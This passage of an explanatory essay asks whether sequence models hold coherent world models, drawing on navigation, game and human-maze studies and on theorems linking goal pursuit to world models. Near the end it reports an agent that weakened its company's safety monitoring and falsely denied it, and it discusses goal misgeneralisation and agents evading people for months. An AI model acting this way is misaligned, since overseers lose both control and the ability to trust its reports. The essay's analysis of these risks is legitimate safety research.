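|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, random walks | 99% of routes valid | Accurate map, running position, compass | Long rides still far from the destination | A stronger position signal, partly |
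| Taxi, efficient routes | 96–99% of routes valid | Compass, fragments of a map | A few forced moves | Random walks as training data |
| Orbits | R² above 0.9999 | Force partly readable, method unknown | Fine-tuning to predict forces | Smooth coordinates and a short window, in a simpler version |
| Othello | Top move almost always legal | Readable board, computed with local rules | Replaced moves, after training on championship games | Random games as training data |
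| Chess | Legal and often strong moves | Signs of look-ahead in one network | Unusual boards, mainly in move quality | Edited activations, partly |
| Go | Superhuman play | Activations that respond to closed loops | Opponents who build loops | More search, partly |
| Short sums | 97% of additions right in one model | Many partial rules, numbers on circles | Changes of format, distant carries | Written steps, in principle |
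| Seating puzzles | Up to 100% solved | Not examined | Several arrangements still possible | Not known |
| Agents | 84% of one set of terminal tasks | Blurred map of a grid, in one agent | One unannounced change | Stating the change, practice with changed tasks |

### What the training data leave out

In both the taxi and the Othello studies, models trained on random sequences handled detours far better than models trained on efficient routes or championship games. This is probably because skilled travellers and players seldom reach the same state in many different ways. If nearly every training ride reaches a certain corner from the south, a rule about the corner and a rule about the last few turns give the same predictions, so training does not favour the first. Random walks reach the corner from every side, and only the rule about the corner predicts correctly in all those cases.

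If this is right, coverage matters more than randomness itself. The random-walk taxi model failed mostly in states that random walks almost never reach. In chess, training on random games made it easier for an opponent to force the model into an illegal move. Good coverage can improve a model's record of the state without making its choice of move reliable.

Next-token accuracy revealed none of these differences, partly because a model can score highly just by grouping states that allow the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues treat this grouping as a defect, while Beckmann and colleagues argue that it makes the taxi model more robust. The two views fit different stages of learning, since the taxi model formed the groups first and handled detours well only once it could also tell individual intersections apart.

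The training objective and the design of the network also matter. Training the taxi model to predict its next internal state improved its encoding of streets. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, training a model to predict several moves at once made it more consistent across routes to the same state, but slightly worse at telling different states apart. Network size affects which layer the map forms in. Beckmann and colleagues could best change the taxi's position at layer 11 of the large random-walk model, but at the later layers 27 and 31 of two narrower ones. They suggest that a narrower network spreads the same computation over more layers.

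### How a shallow network imitates a long process

Tracking a taxi or a game is naturally a step-by-step job. At each step *t*, *q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, σₜ), where the rule δ combines the previous state *q*ₜ₋₁ with the latest input σₜ to give the new state *q*ₜ. A transformer usually has far fewer layers than the sequence has steps, so it cannot give each step its own layer. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed how it can still get the right answer by using a shortcut, which they define as a solution that needs a number of layers that grows more slowly than the length of the sequence.

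One such method combines inputs before computing the state. Given eight moves, the first layer computes the effect of each neighbouring pair of moves on every possible starting state. The second layer combines the pairs into fours, and the third combines the fours into one rule for all eight. Because each layer doubles the number of moves combined, 100 moves need only seven layers. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate every finite automaton in roughly this way.

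A network can simulate many automata with a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. For example, if a lamp is initially off and each press of a button switches it on or off, it is on whenever the number of presses is odd, so a single layer can count the presses and look up whether the count is odd or even. For other automata, such as one that tracks arbitrary reorderings of five objects, a standard conjecture in complexity theory implies that no reasonably sized network of fixed depth can succeed on sequences of every length.

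Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs, to see whether training finds shortcuts. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences, although many runs were unstable. Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy, since the networks were trained on at most a million of the 2¹⁰⁰ or more possible sequences.

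The lamp case shows where shortcuts fail. In training, each input was a press with probability one half, so more than 99 per cent of sequences contained between 35 and 65 presses. A million such sequences would almost certainly include none with 80 presses. When the researchers made presses more or less common, accuracy fell, with errors concentrated at counts that were rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. A recurrent network, which updates a stored summary after each input, made no errors in either test.

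This gives a second explanation for incoherence, besides heuristic bundles. The lamp is off after 40 presses and also after 80. A network that tracks the lamp will treat the two histories alike, but one that tracks the number of presses may be right after 40 and wrong after 80. It would then fail the compression test even though it follows one general method, because that method depends on the count, which is not part of the state and which the training data only partly cover. However, Liu and colleagues examined the internal workings of only a few networks and do not claim that the rest follow the methods in their proofs.

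They also fixed these errors by training the transformer to write down the state after each input and making it attend mainly to recent tokens. It then made no errors with unusual counts or longer sequences. In this small case, at least, writing down the steps gives the consistency that it should in principle give for sums and seating puzzles. It is slower, because the model has to take the steps one after another.

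### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect a more general fault in how networks learn. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. They compare such a representation to a program full of copied and pasted code. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which stores each regularity once and represents independent things separately.

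Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained a second network with the same layout by gradient descent, starting from random weights, until it drew almost the same skull.

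Because the input is only a position, the researchers could display every neuron's activity as a picture. Left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers of the evolved network and persisted, while in the trained network the two halves of the picture matched only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, but similar changes in the trained network only distorted the picture.

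An old example from language models is GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 instead of 9 every time. KataGo learned about loops one shape and size at a time, which would also fit the hypothesis. The arithmetic studies fit it less well, because they found that Llama models use a shared core of neurons for sums in symbols, code and words.

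One objection is that a network may store a tidy feature across many neurons, so that pictures of single neurons look disorderly. To address this, Kumar and colleagues also looked at combinations of neurons and changed the weights in random directions, and the trained network still looked disordered. A more serious limitation is that training covered every point of the picture, so the skull experiment has no unfamiliar inputs. It shows that the two networks react differently to changes in their weights, but not that a fractured network fails on new inputs. The comparison is also unusual because the evolved network's layout developed together with the picture.

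There is some evidence that ordinary training does not always mix together the representations of independent things. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers trained on next-token prediction learned to represent independent parts of an artificial world separately, even when they had enough dimensions to represent every combination of the parts jointly. Real data, however, rarely divide so neatly into independent parts.

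A follow-up by some of the hypothesis's supporters supports the same conclusion. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations, and rewarded the main network for making them easy to compress. They tested this on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, an ordinary transformer learned its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve problems it had not seen. Adding the second network cut the typical number of steps to about a twelfth, not counting the computation used to train the second network.

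The ordinary transformer eventually developed regular internal patterns, so gradient descent can find them without help. Kumar and colleagues limit their claim to conventional training towards a single fixed objective and call fracture a tendency. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) attributes the tendency to the rarity of unified solutions among the networks that solve a given problem. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence so far comes mostly from pictures and small puzzles, and does not show how common fracture is in large language models.

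### Which test answers which question

The skull networks behave the same but have different internals. The taxi study found another kind of mismatch, in which the random-walk model's outputs suggested a tangled map but its activations contained an accurate one. Such disagreements are expected because tests of behaviour and tests of internals measure different things.

| Question | Suitable test | What it leaves open |
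|---|---|---|
| Are the model's predictions legal on familiar inputs? | Next-token test | Whether it tracks the state |
| Do its answers depend only on the state? | Compression and distinction | Where an inconsistency arises |
| Do its activations contain the state? | Probe | Whether it uses that information |
| Does it use the state? | Intervention | Whether it does so reliably in unusual cases |
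| Does it apply the state to a new task? | Inductive bias probe | Whether fine-tuning erased what it knew |
| Does it still succeed when circumstances change? | Detours, altered tasks, adversaries | Why it fails |

Beckmann and colleagues draw on philosophy for two conditions a system must meet to represent its world. Its internal structure must match the world's, and it must use that match. Probes test the first condition, and interventions test the second. Neither condition guarantees good performance under stress, since two taxi models trained on random walks had similar maps but performed very differently on detours.

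A behavioural score can also be informative without measuring what its designers intended. As destinations became more distant, the taxi model's compression score fell and its illegal moves rose, with a correlation of −0.96 between the two. The score was therefore a good measure of reliability on long rides, though it poorly measured whether the model recognised the shared corner. Behavioural tests under realistic disturbances are the most direct way to predict whether a system will work, while internal tests are more useful for deciding what to repair.

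### People in an impossible maze

People also navigate with imperfect knowledge of where things are. In *Wormholes in virtual space*, Warren, Rothman and colleagues tested whether that knowledge is at least consistent by building a virtual maze that no consistent flat map could describe. Volunteers walked around a room wearing headsets that showed a hedge maze, 11 metres across, with eight objects in it. In one version, two invisible "wormholes" moved the walker 6 or 10 metres to another part of the maze and turned the view by 90 degrees. The scenery matched on both sides, so volunteers saw no change as they crossed.

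Twenty people learned the wormhole maze and 19 learned an ordinary version. Both groups needed fewer than two training trials per object on average, and did not differ significantly. Half of each group then had to find routes between objects. When a wormhole offered a shorter route, people took it in 84 per cent of trials, and their routes were about half as long as the ordinary group's.

The others took a shortcut test. They walked to one object, the hedges vanished, and they had to walk straight to where they remembered another object being. For objects near a wormhole, the ordinary group's average direction was off by 4 degrees. The wormhole group's was off by 37 degrees, always towards the place where the wormhole made the object seem to be. A memory that fully followed the wormhole would have given 45 degrees, and a second experiment with 11 people gave 42. Only one of all the people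 who walked the wormhole maze reported noticing anything odd.

These people would fail a human version of the compression test. They could walk from the centre to an object without error, but when they started from another object, they headed for a spot several metres from the target, so the location they remembered depended on where they started. Warren and colleagues conclude that people do not store a single map with common coordinates. They propose that people store a *labelled graph*, a network of places and paths with a rough length for each path and a rough angle for each junction. These lengths and angles need not agree with one another.

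*Non Euclidean navigation* (Warren, 2019) describes another test, with seven objects placed along a looping corridor. In the impossible version, the corridor did not close properly. People's errors drifted to the left when they pointed to the objects in clockwise order, and to the right when they pointed in anticlockwise order. A single fixed map would not produce opposite errors for the same objects.

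Baumann and Mallot (2023) dispute this conclusion in *Metric information in cognitive maps*. They fitted a flat map to the same path lengths and angles. This map was heavily distorted but consistent, and it predicted the wormhole shortcuts about as well as the labelled graph did. The average errors were 15 degrees for the map and 12 for the graph in the first experiment, and 2 and 6 in the second. Neither difference was significant, though with 10 and 11 people only a large one would have been. The procedure produced two candidate maps, and Baumann and Mallot gave the map an advantage over the graph by reporting the candidate that matched people's shortcuts better, even though it fitted the measurements worse.

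A newer experiment supports the idea that people form consistent but wrong maps. McAvan and McNamara (2026), in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, had 64 people explore two adjoining virtual rooms. For half of them, the rooms overlapped by a metre, which is impossible in a real building. None of them mentioned the overlap afterwards, and when they drew maps, they shrank the rooms to fit side by side. Their pointing errors averaged 45 degrees, compared with 17 for the people whose rooms didn't overlap, and were largest for directions that the shrunken layout reverses. Whether people form an inconsistent graph or a consistent but wrong map may depend on how an environment violates Euclidean geometry.

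### Is full coherence a fair standard?

Probably no person's knowledge of a city would meet the strict behavioural definition of a world model. But the wormhole studies are weak support for excusing the taxi models, because their participants had no correct flat map to learn, whereas Manhattan has one. In the ordinary maze, people's shortcuts varied by about 28 degrees from trial to trial but were nearly right on average, which looks more like imprecision than inconsistency. The studies do show that people can learn an environment and find their way through it without checking whether their knowledge of it is consistent.

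Full coherence therefore makes sense as an ideal that a system can approach, but not as a test of competence. A more useful measure is how well a system finds its way when its usual route is blocked. *Non Euclidean navigation* describes another maze experiment, in which people explored for ten minutes and then had to walk to named objects, with the shortest route blocked on 40 per cent of trials. They completed only a little over half of all trials in time, but 90 per cent of their successful detours followed routes they had never walked before, and 73 per cent were the shortest available. A person with only a graph of places and paths can do this by joining known stretches in a new order, without knowing exactly where everything is.

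People also rely on habit. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* (Muryy and Glennerster, 2021) reports that people could usually find the shortest route even in impossible mazes, where they pointed very inaccurately towards targets. In those mazes, their choices at junctions depended more on which turn had led to a target before. When obstacles keep changing, rats and people may use something between habit and planning. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* reports that both moved most like artificial agents that store which places tend to follow which, and that people also moved partly like agents that plan ahead.

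Above all, people can look around for landmarks. In another experiment from the same review, people who tried to walk directly to a remembered spot missed it by 47 per cent of the distance on a bare plain, 11 per cent with coloured poles scattered about, and 3 per cent with a cluster of poles around the target. The taxi model has no landmarks and is more like a person walking blindfolded and counting turns. Strengthening its position signal after every move gave it something like a landmark at each corner.

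Landmarks can also hide errors. Warren argues that almost nobody noticed the wormholes because people reset their sense of position whenever they recognise a familiar object. Someone who came out of a wormhole and saw a known object took it as proof of being in the usual place, and so no longer sensed a mismatch with the distance they had just walked.

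## What brittleness implies for pursuing goals in new situations

People found their way through an impossible maze with inconsistent or badly distorted knowledge of it, so an artificial agent might also reach its goals without a coherent world model. Whether it can do so matters for judging how dangerous such agents could become. The failures in the earlier cases suggest a sceptical argument:

1. A dangerous agent, meaning one that causes serious harm by working towards something nobody wanted, would need robust goal pursuit, because circumstances would change and people would try to stop it.
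2. Robust goal pursuit requires a coherent world model.
3. Sequence predictors hold heuristic bundles instead of coherent world models.
4. Sequence predictors are therefore unlikely to be dangerous agents.

Brittleness is limited evidence that a sequence predictor will fail to pursue goals in new situations, or that it will be harmless if it does fail. The mathematical results that tie goal pursuit to world models apply only to agents that do well at a very wide range of goals, so they don't rule out an agent that pursues a few goals without a world model. Some sequence predictors also have accurate world models. Even an agent that doesn't pursue any goal robustly can cause harm by misjudging its situation.

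### Critics who stop at unreliability

The best-known critics of language models accept something like the claim about heuristic bundles but do not conclude that the models are safe. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blamed GPT-3's mistakes on "a lack of cognitive models of the world" and concluded that such systems were not stable or trustworthy. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, gave the same reason for doubting that larger models would avoid such mistakes. Mitchell's doubts about abstract world models also concern what language models can do. According to Marketplace (2025), Marcus still held that people should program some of the rules of the world into AI systems.

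Unreliability can itself make a system dangerous. One of Marcus's examples was a test of GPT-3 as a medical adviser, in which it encouraged a simulated patient who talked of suicide.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) come closer to the conclusion about danger in *The Hot Mess of AI*, where they expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their evidence is that models' errors vary from one attempt to the next, not that the models lack a world model.

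### What an agent's choices reveal

Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind support the claim that robust goal pursuit requires a world model. Each shows that if an agent chooses well in many situations, an observer could work out how the world behaves from the agent's choices alone.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision after someone has altered its environment. The agent knows what the alteration was. They ask how much the agent must also know about the environment's causal structure, meaning which things influence which others and how strongly.

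Suppose a driver can cross a river by bridge or by tunnel. The bridge is worth 1 point if it is open and 0 if it is closed. The tunnel is always worth 0.4. The bridge is normally open with probability *p*, which the observer does not know. The observer announces an extra chance *q* that someone will close the bridge. On average the bridge is then worth (1 − *q*)*p*, so a perfect driver switches to the tunnel when this drops below 0.4. If the observer raises *q* gradually and the driver switches at *q* = 0.5, then *p* must be 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. *Regret* is the average number of points the driver loses compared with the best decision. If the driver's regret can be as high as 0.05, the observer can conclude from the same switch only that *p* is between 0.7 and 0.9.

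Richens and Everitt prove a general version of this. If an agent's regret is at most δ after every such alteration, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the outcome. The model's error is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find decisions with low regret.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including random mixtures of changes. Its decision must not affect the environment, which excludes most games and journeys, although Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to them. The theorem also does not cover environments in which the same decision is always best, or a few finely balanced exceptions.

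Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act many times in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can get from any state to any other, and a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state with a fixed probability *P*. The agent sees the current state and never chooses at random. A goal is a list of up to *n* sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. They assume that the agent's chance of success on every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

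An observer can then estimate *P* by offering the agent bets. For example, the agent has to try the same turn 100 times, and can aim either for at most *k* successes or for more than *k*. Its first action shows which it has chosen. If the turn works 90 per cent of the time, a perfect agent bets on "more than *k*" as long as *k* is below 90, and on "at most *k*" from then on. The switching point reveals *P*. Richens and colleagues prove that the observer's estimate *P̂* satisfies

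|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a turn that works 90 per cent of the time, this gives the following maximum errors:

| Longest goal (*n*) | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 sub-goals | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 101 sub-goals | 0.045 | 0.060 |
| 1,001 sub-goals | 0.014 | 0.019 |

If an agent has even half the best possible chance of success on every goal made up of 1,001 sub-goals, it must have an accurate map.

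The bound gives little information about rare events. With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate for an event with a probability of 0.001 could be off by 0.0047, so the agent may never have learned that the event can happen. Short-sighted agents, which have to meet every goal with their next action, need no world model. Even if they act perfectly, nothing definite about *P* can be inferred from their choices.

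Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violate their theorem's assumptions. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The observer's average error was still low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. For the latter, the estimate is less accurate and δ must be below 0.5, but the error still shrinks towards zero as goals get longer.

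### Reading the theorems backwards

The sceptical argument is that an agent with a poor map will pursue goals poorly. Suppose an agent's choices imply that a turn works half the time, when it works 90 per cent of the time. This error of 0.4 exceeds the bound for *n* = 11 and δ = 0.88, so on at least one goal with 11 or fewer sub-goals, the agent must have less than 12 per cent of the best possible chance of success.

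But failing at one goal doesn't show that the agent would fail at others. The failed goal may be an odd bet about one turn, and the agent may do well on every journey that avoids that turn. The taxi model trained on shortest paths completed nearly all undisturbed rides with only fragments of a map, and KataGo is superhuman in ordinary play although it misjudges loops. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the same point about design, that an agent's world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. A dangerous agent would need to be right only about what affected its goal and people's attempts to stop it.

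The theorems also don't establish what form the world model takes. In their sense, an agent "contains" a world model if an observer can calculate the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. A heuristic bundle large enough to choose well for every goal would qualify, just as a lookup table for tic-tac-toe meets Vafa and colleagues' behavioural definition. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. The sceptical argument therefore uses "world model" in two senses, because the theorems are about how an agent behaves and the claim about heuristic bundles is about what is inside the network.

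An accurate map does not guarantee success either. The random-walk taxi model had one but still often failed when forced to take many detours. Adapting to a changed environment also takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Richens and colleagues give the example of two things that always change together. An agent can reach any goal in the original environment without knowing which of the two causes the other, but it needs that knowledge once someone changes one of them separately.

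### Approximate models in networks and people

The earlier cases only partly support the claim that sequence predictors hold heuristic bundles instead of world models. The taxi models trained on efficient routes and the language models that failed the seating puzzles may fit it. But the taxi model trained on random walks has an internal map, and Othello-GPT has both a representation of the board and a bundle of rules. An agent that plans with a program simulating its environment, as one did in the games without stated rules, has a usable world model even if its neural network does not.

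The writer Scott Alexander, who debated Marcus in 2022, questions the contrast between pattern-matching and world models. In Alexander's view, people also think in messy patterns, which approximate a proper world model only when they work well. Alexander gave some of Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, while GPT-3 got 63 per cent. Alexander asked whether the child had a world model.

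Marcus answered in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that human flaws are the wrong standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. People are bad at arithmetic, but making arithmetic errors does not make a machine AGI. In *Open Thread 228*, Alexander compared his estimates with Marcus's. He gave a 40 per cent chance of reaching AGI without a new paradigm, and Marcus gave 10 per cent. For reaching it without symbol manipulation, the use of explicit facts and rules as in older AI, Alexander gave 66 per cent and Marcus 20 per cent.

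Marcus is right that human errors do not excuse a machine's errors when the question is how well AI should reason. But that point does not support the sceptical argument about danger, because people with only approximate world models pursue goals in new situations all the time, and some of them do great harm. The argument also covers only sequence predictors. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, and probably deep learning, even if it needs a new paradigm. Evidence that sequence predictors are brittle would not show that such a successor was brittle.

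### Skills that outlast the goal

An agent in an unfamiliar situation may keep its skills but stop pursuing the goal its developers intended. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data.

The classic example is CoinRun, a video game where an agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels with the coin always at the far end. When the coin was moved, an agent would still run skilfully to the end of the level and miss it. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal.

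More varied training helped here, as it did with taxi routes. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere in the level. But variety can also make an agent's skills more robust, and if it does so without correcting the goal, it produces a capable agent with the wrong goal. That outcome should be unlikely if the sceptical argument is right.

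Language models can make similar mistakes. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test in which Gopher, an early language model, had to evaluate expressions. Gopher had learned to ask for the values of unknown variables, and it kept asking questions when there were no unknowns. Arghal and colleagues found a milder effect in their grid-walking agent. When another route was just as short, the agent still took the one with a useless key in 67 per cent of runs.

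The problem is hard to spot in advance. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a proof that training in an environment that does not distinguish between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in training, so observing the agent there doesn't reveal which one it has learned. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead examines the training history for evidence of the learned goal. Its agents learn to pursue one kind of object, or first one kind and then another. The researchers then put them in unfamiliar environments with two objects and record which they choose.

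Most of these experiments used small agents in simple games. They show how an agent can end up with the wrong goal, but not how often this happens to the agents people now use.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

An agent that has learned the wrong goal goes wrong in the same way each time. Hägele and colleagues tried to measure how much of models' error is systematic in this sense. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and split its error into two parts:

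error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much the results differ between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all since superseded, and the tasks included science questions and programming. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer and took more actions. Even on the same question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. Model size had no uniform effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more systematic than smaller models' on easy questions, but equally or slightly more varied on the hardest ones. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, but an agent acting in the real world often cannot undo its actions and try again.

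Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future failures may look like accidents. In their hypothetical example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down, which shows that an incoherent failure can still be catastrophic.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a high share of variance does not show how large the error is or how dangerous the model is. For example, if a model passes a pass-or-fail programming test in one attempt out of ten, its error is 0.9, with 0.81 from bias and 0.09 from variance. Its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is therefore 0.1. If it passes nine times out of ten, its error is 0.1, with 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance, and its error-incoherence is 0.9. For a single test of this kind, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so the better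 model counts as more incoherent. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues stress that they are measuring the make-up of errors, not their frequency.

They also set limits on their conclusion. They expect the bias from a badly chosen training objective to dominate a model's errors as the model becomes more capable. Their measure also requires a known right answer, so it provides little information about hidden or open-ended goals.

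This kind of incoherence also differs from an incoherent world model. The rule that any length in metres is greater than any length in centimetres always wrongly ranks 1.2 m above 130 cm, so its error-incoherence is zero. KataGo likewise lost to the same trick repeatedly. A heuristic bundle can therefore fail consistently, and anyone who discovers the failure can exploit it.

### When an agent misreads its situation

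An agent can cause harm without having a goal of its own. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that an OpenAI agent took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, then falsely denied doing so. This was one of two such cases OpenAI described that month. The company said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

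If the agent misjudged what its instructions allowed, its failure resembles those in the altered office and terminal tasks, where agents skilled at the work misjudged the circumstances. That would not explain the agent's false denial. Whether or not it misjudged its instructions, its competence made the mistake more serious by enabling it to weaken the monitoring system.

Mistakes in long tasks can be hard to trace. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), such a failure starts at a single step and spreads through the rest of the run. Six leading models were tested on finding that step in records of agents' work. In software engineering, DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the exact step only 18 per cent of the time and Qwen 3.5-397B only 19 per cent, and the other four did similarly poorly. Judging whether a record contained any error was much easier.

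Brittleness is more reassuring when an agent would have to evade people for months in circumstances unlike its training. Suppose the agent faces 100 new situations, and a mistake in any of them would ruin its plan. If it has a 95 per cent chance of handling each one, independently of the others, it has a 0.6 per cent chance of handling them all. If its chance in each situation is 99.9 per cent, its overall chance rises to about 90 per cent. Brittleness is therefore reassuring only while agents make mistakes fairly often, which developers are working to change. It is even less reassuring if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

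### Freelance projects and new situations

Agents are improving quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) measures how often they complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

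A freelance project has its own files and requirements, so an agent cannot finish it just by repeating a memorised answer. A sixteenfold rise in the index's overall score in 13 months is strong evidence that agents have become much better at completing whole pieces of work. It is weaker evidence that they can handle new situations, because the projects are ordinary professional work that may resemble much of the training data, and the score does not separate familiar projects from unfamiliar ones. The index also does not test what happens when someone changes an important fact without telling the agent. A more direct test would give the same agent each project with and without such a change.

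The terminal tasks included that comparison, and the results show that an agent can be brittle and still cope well with change. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5 did much worse after an unannounced change, but it still did better on the changed tasks than Mistral-Large-3 did on the originals. The researchers' choice of tasks may have favoured GPT-5.5, but the comparison shows why the size of the drop is a poor guide to danger. An agent's ability to act in a new situation depends on how much skill it has left.
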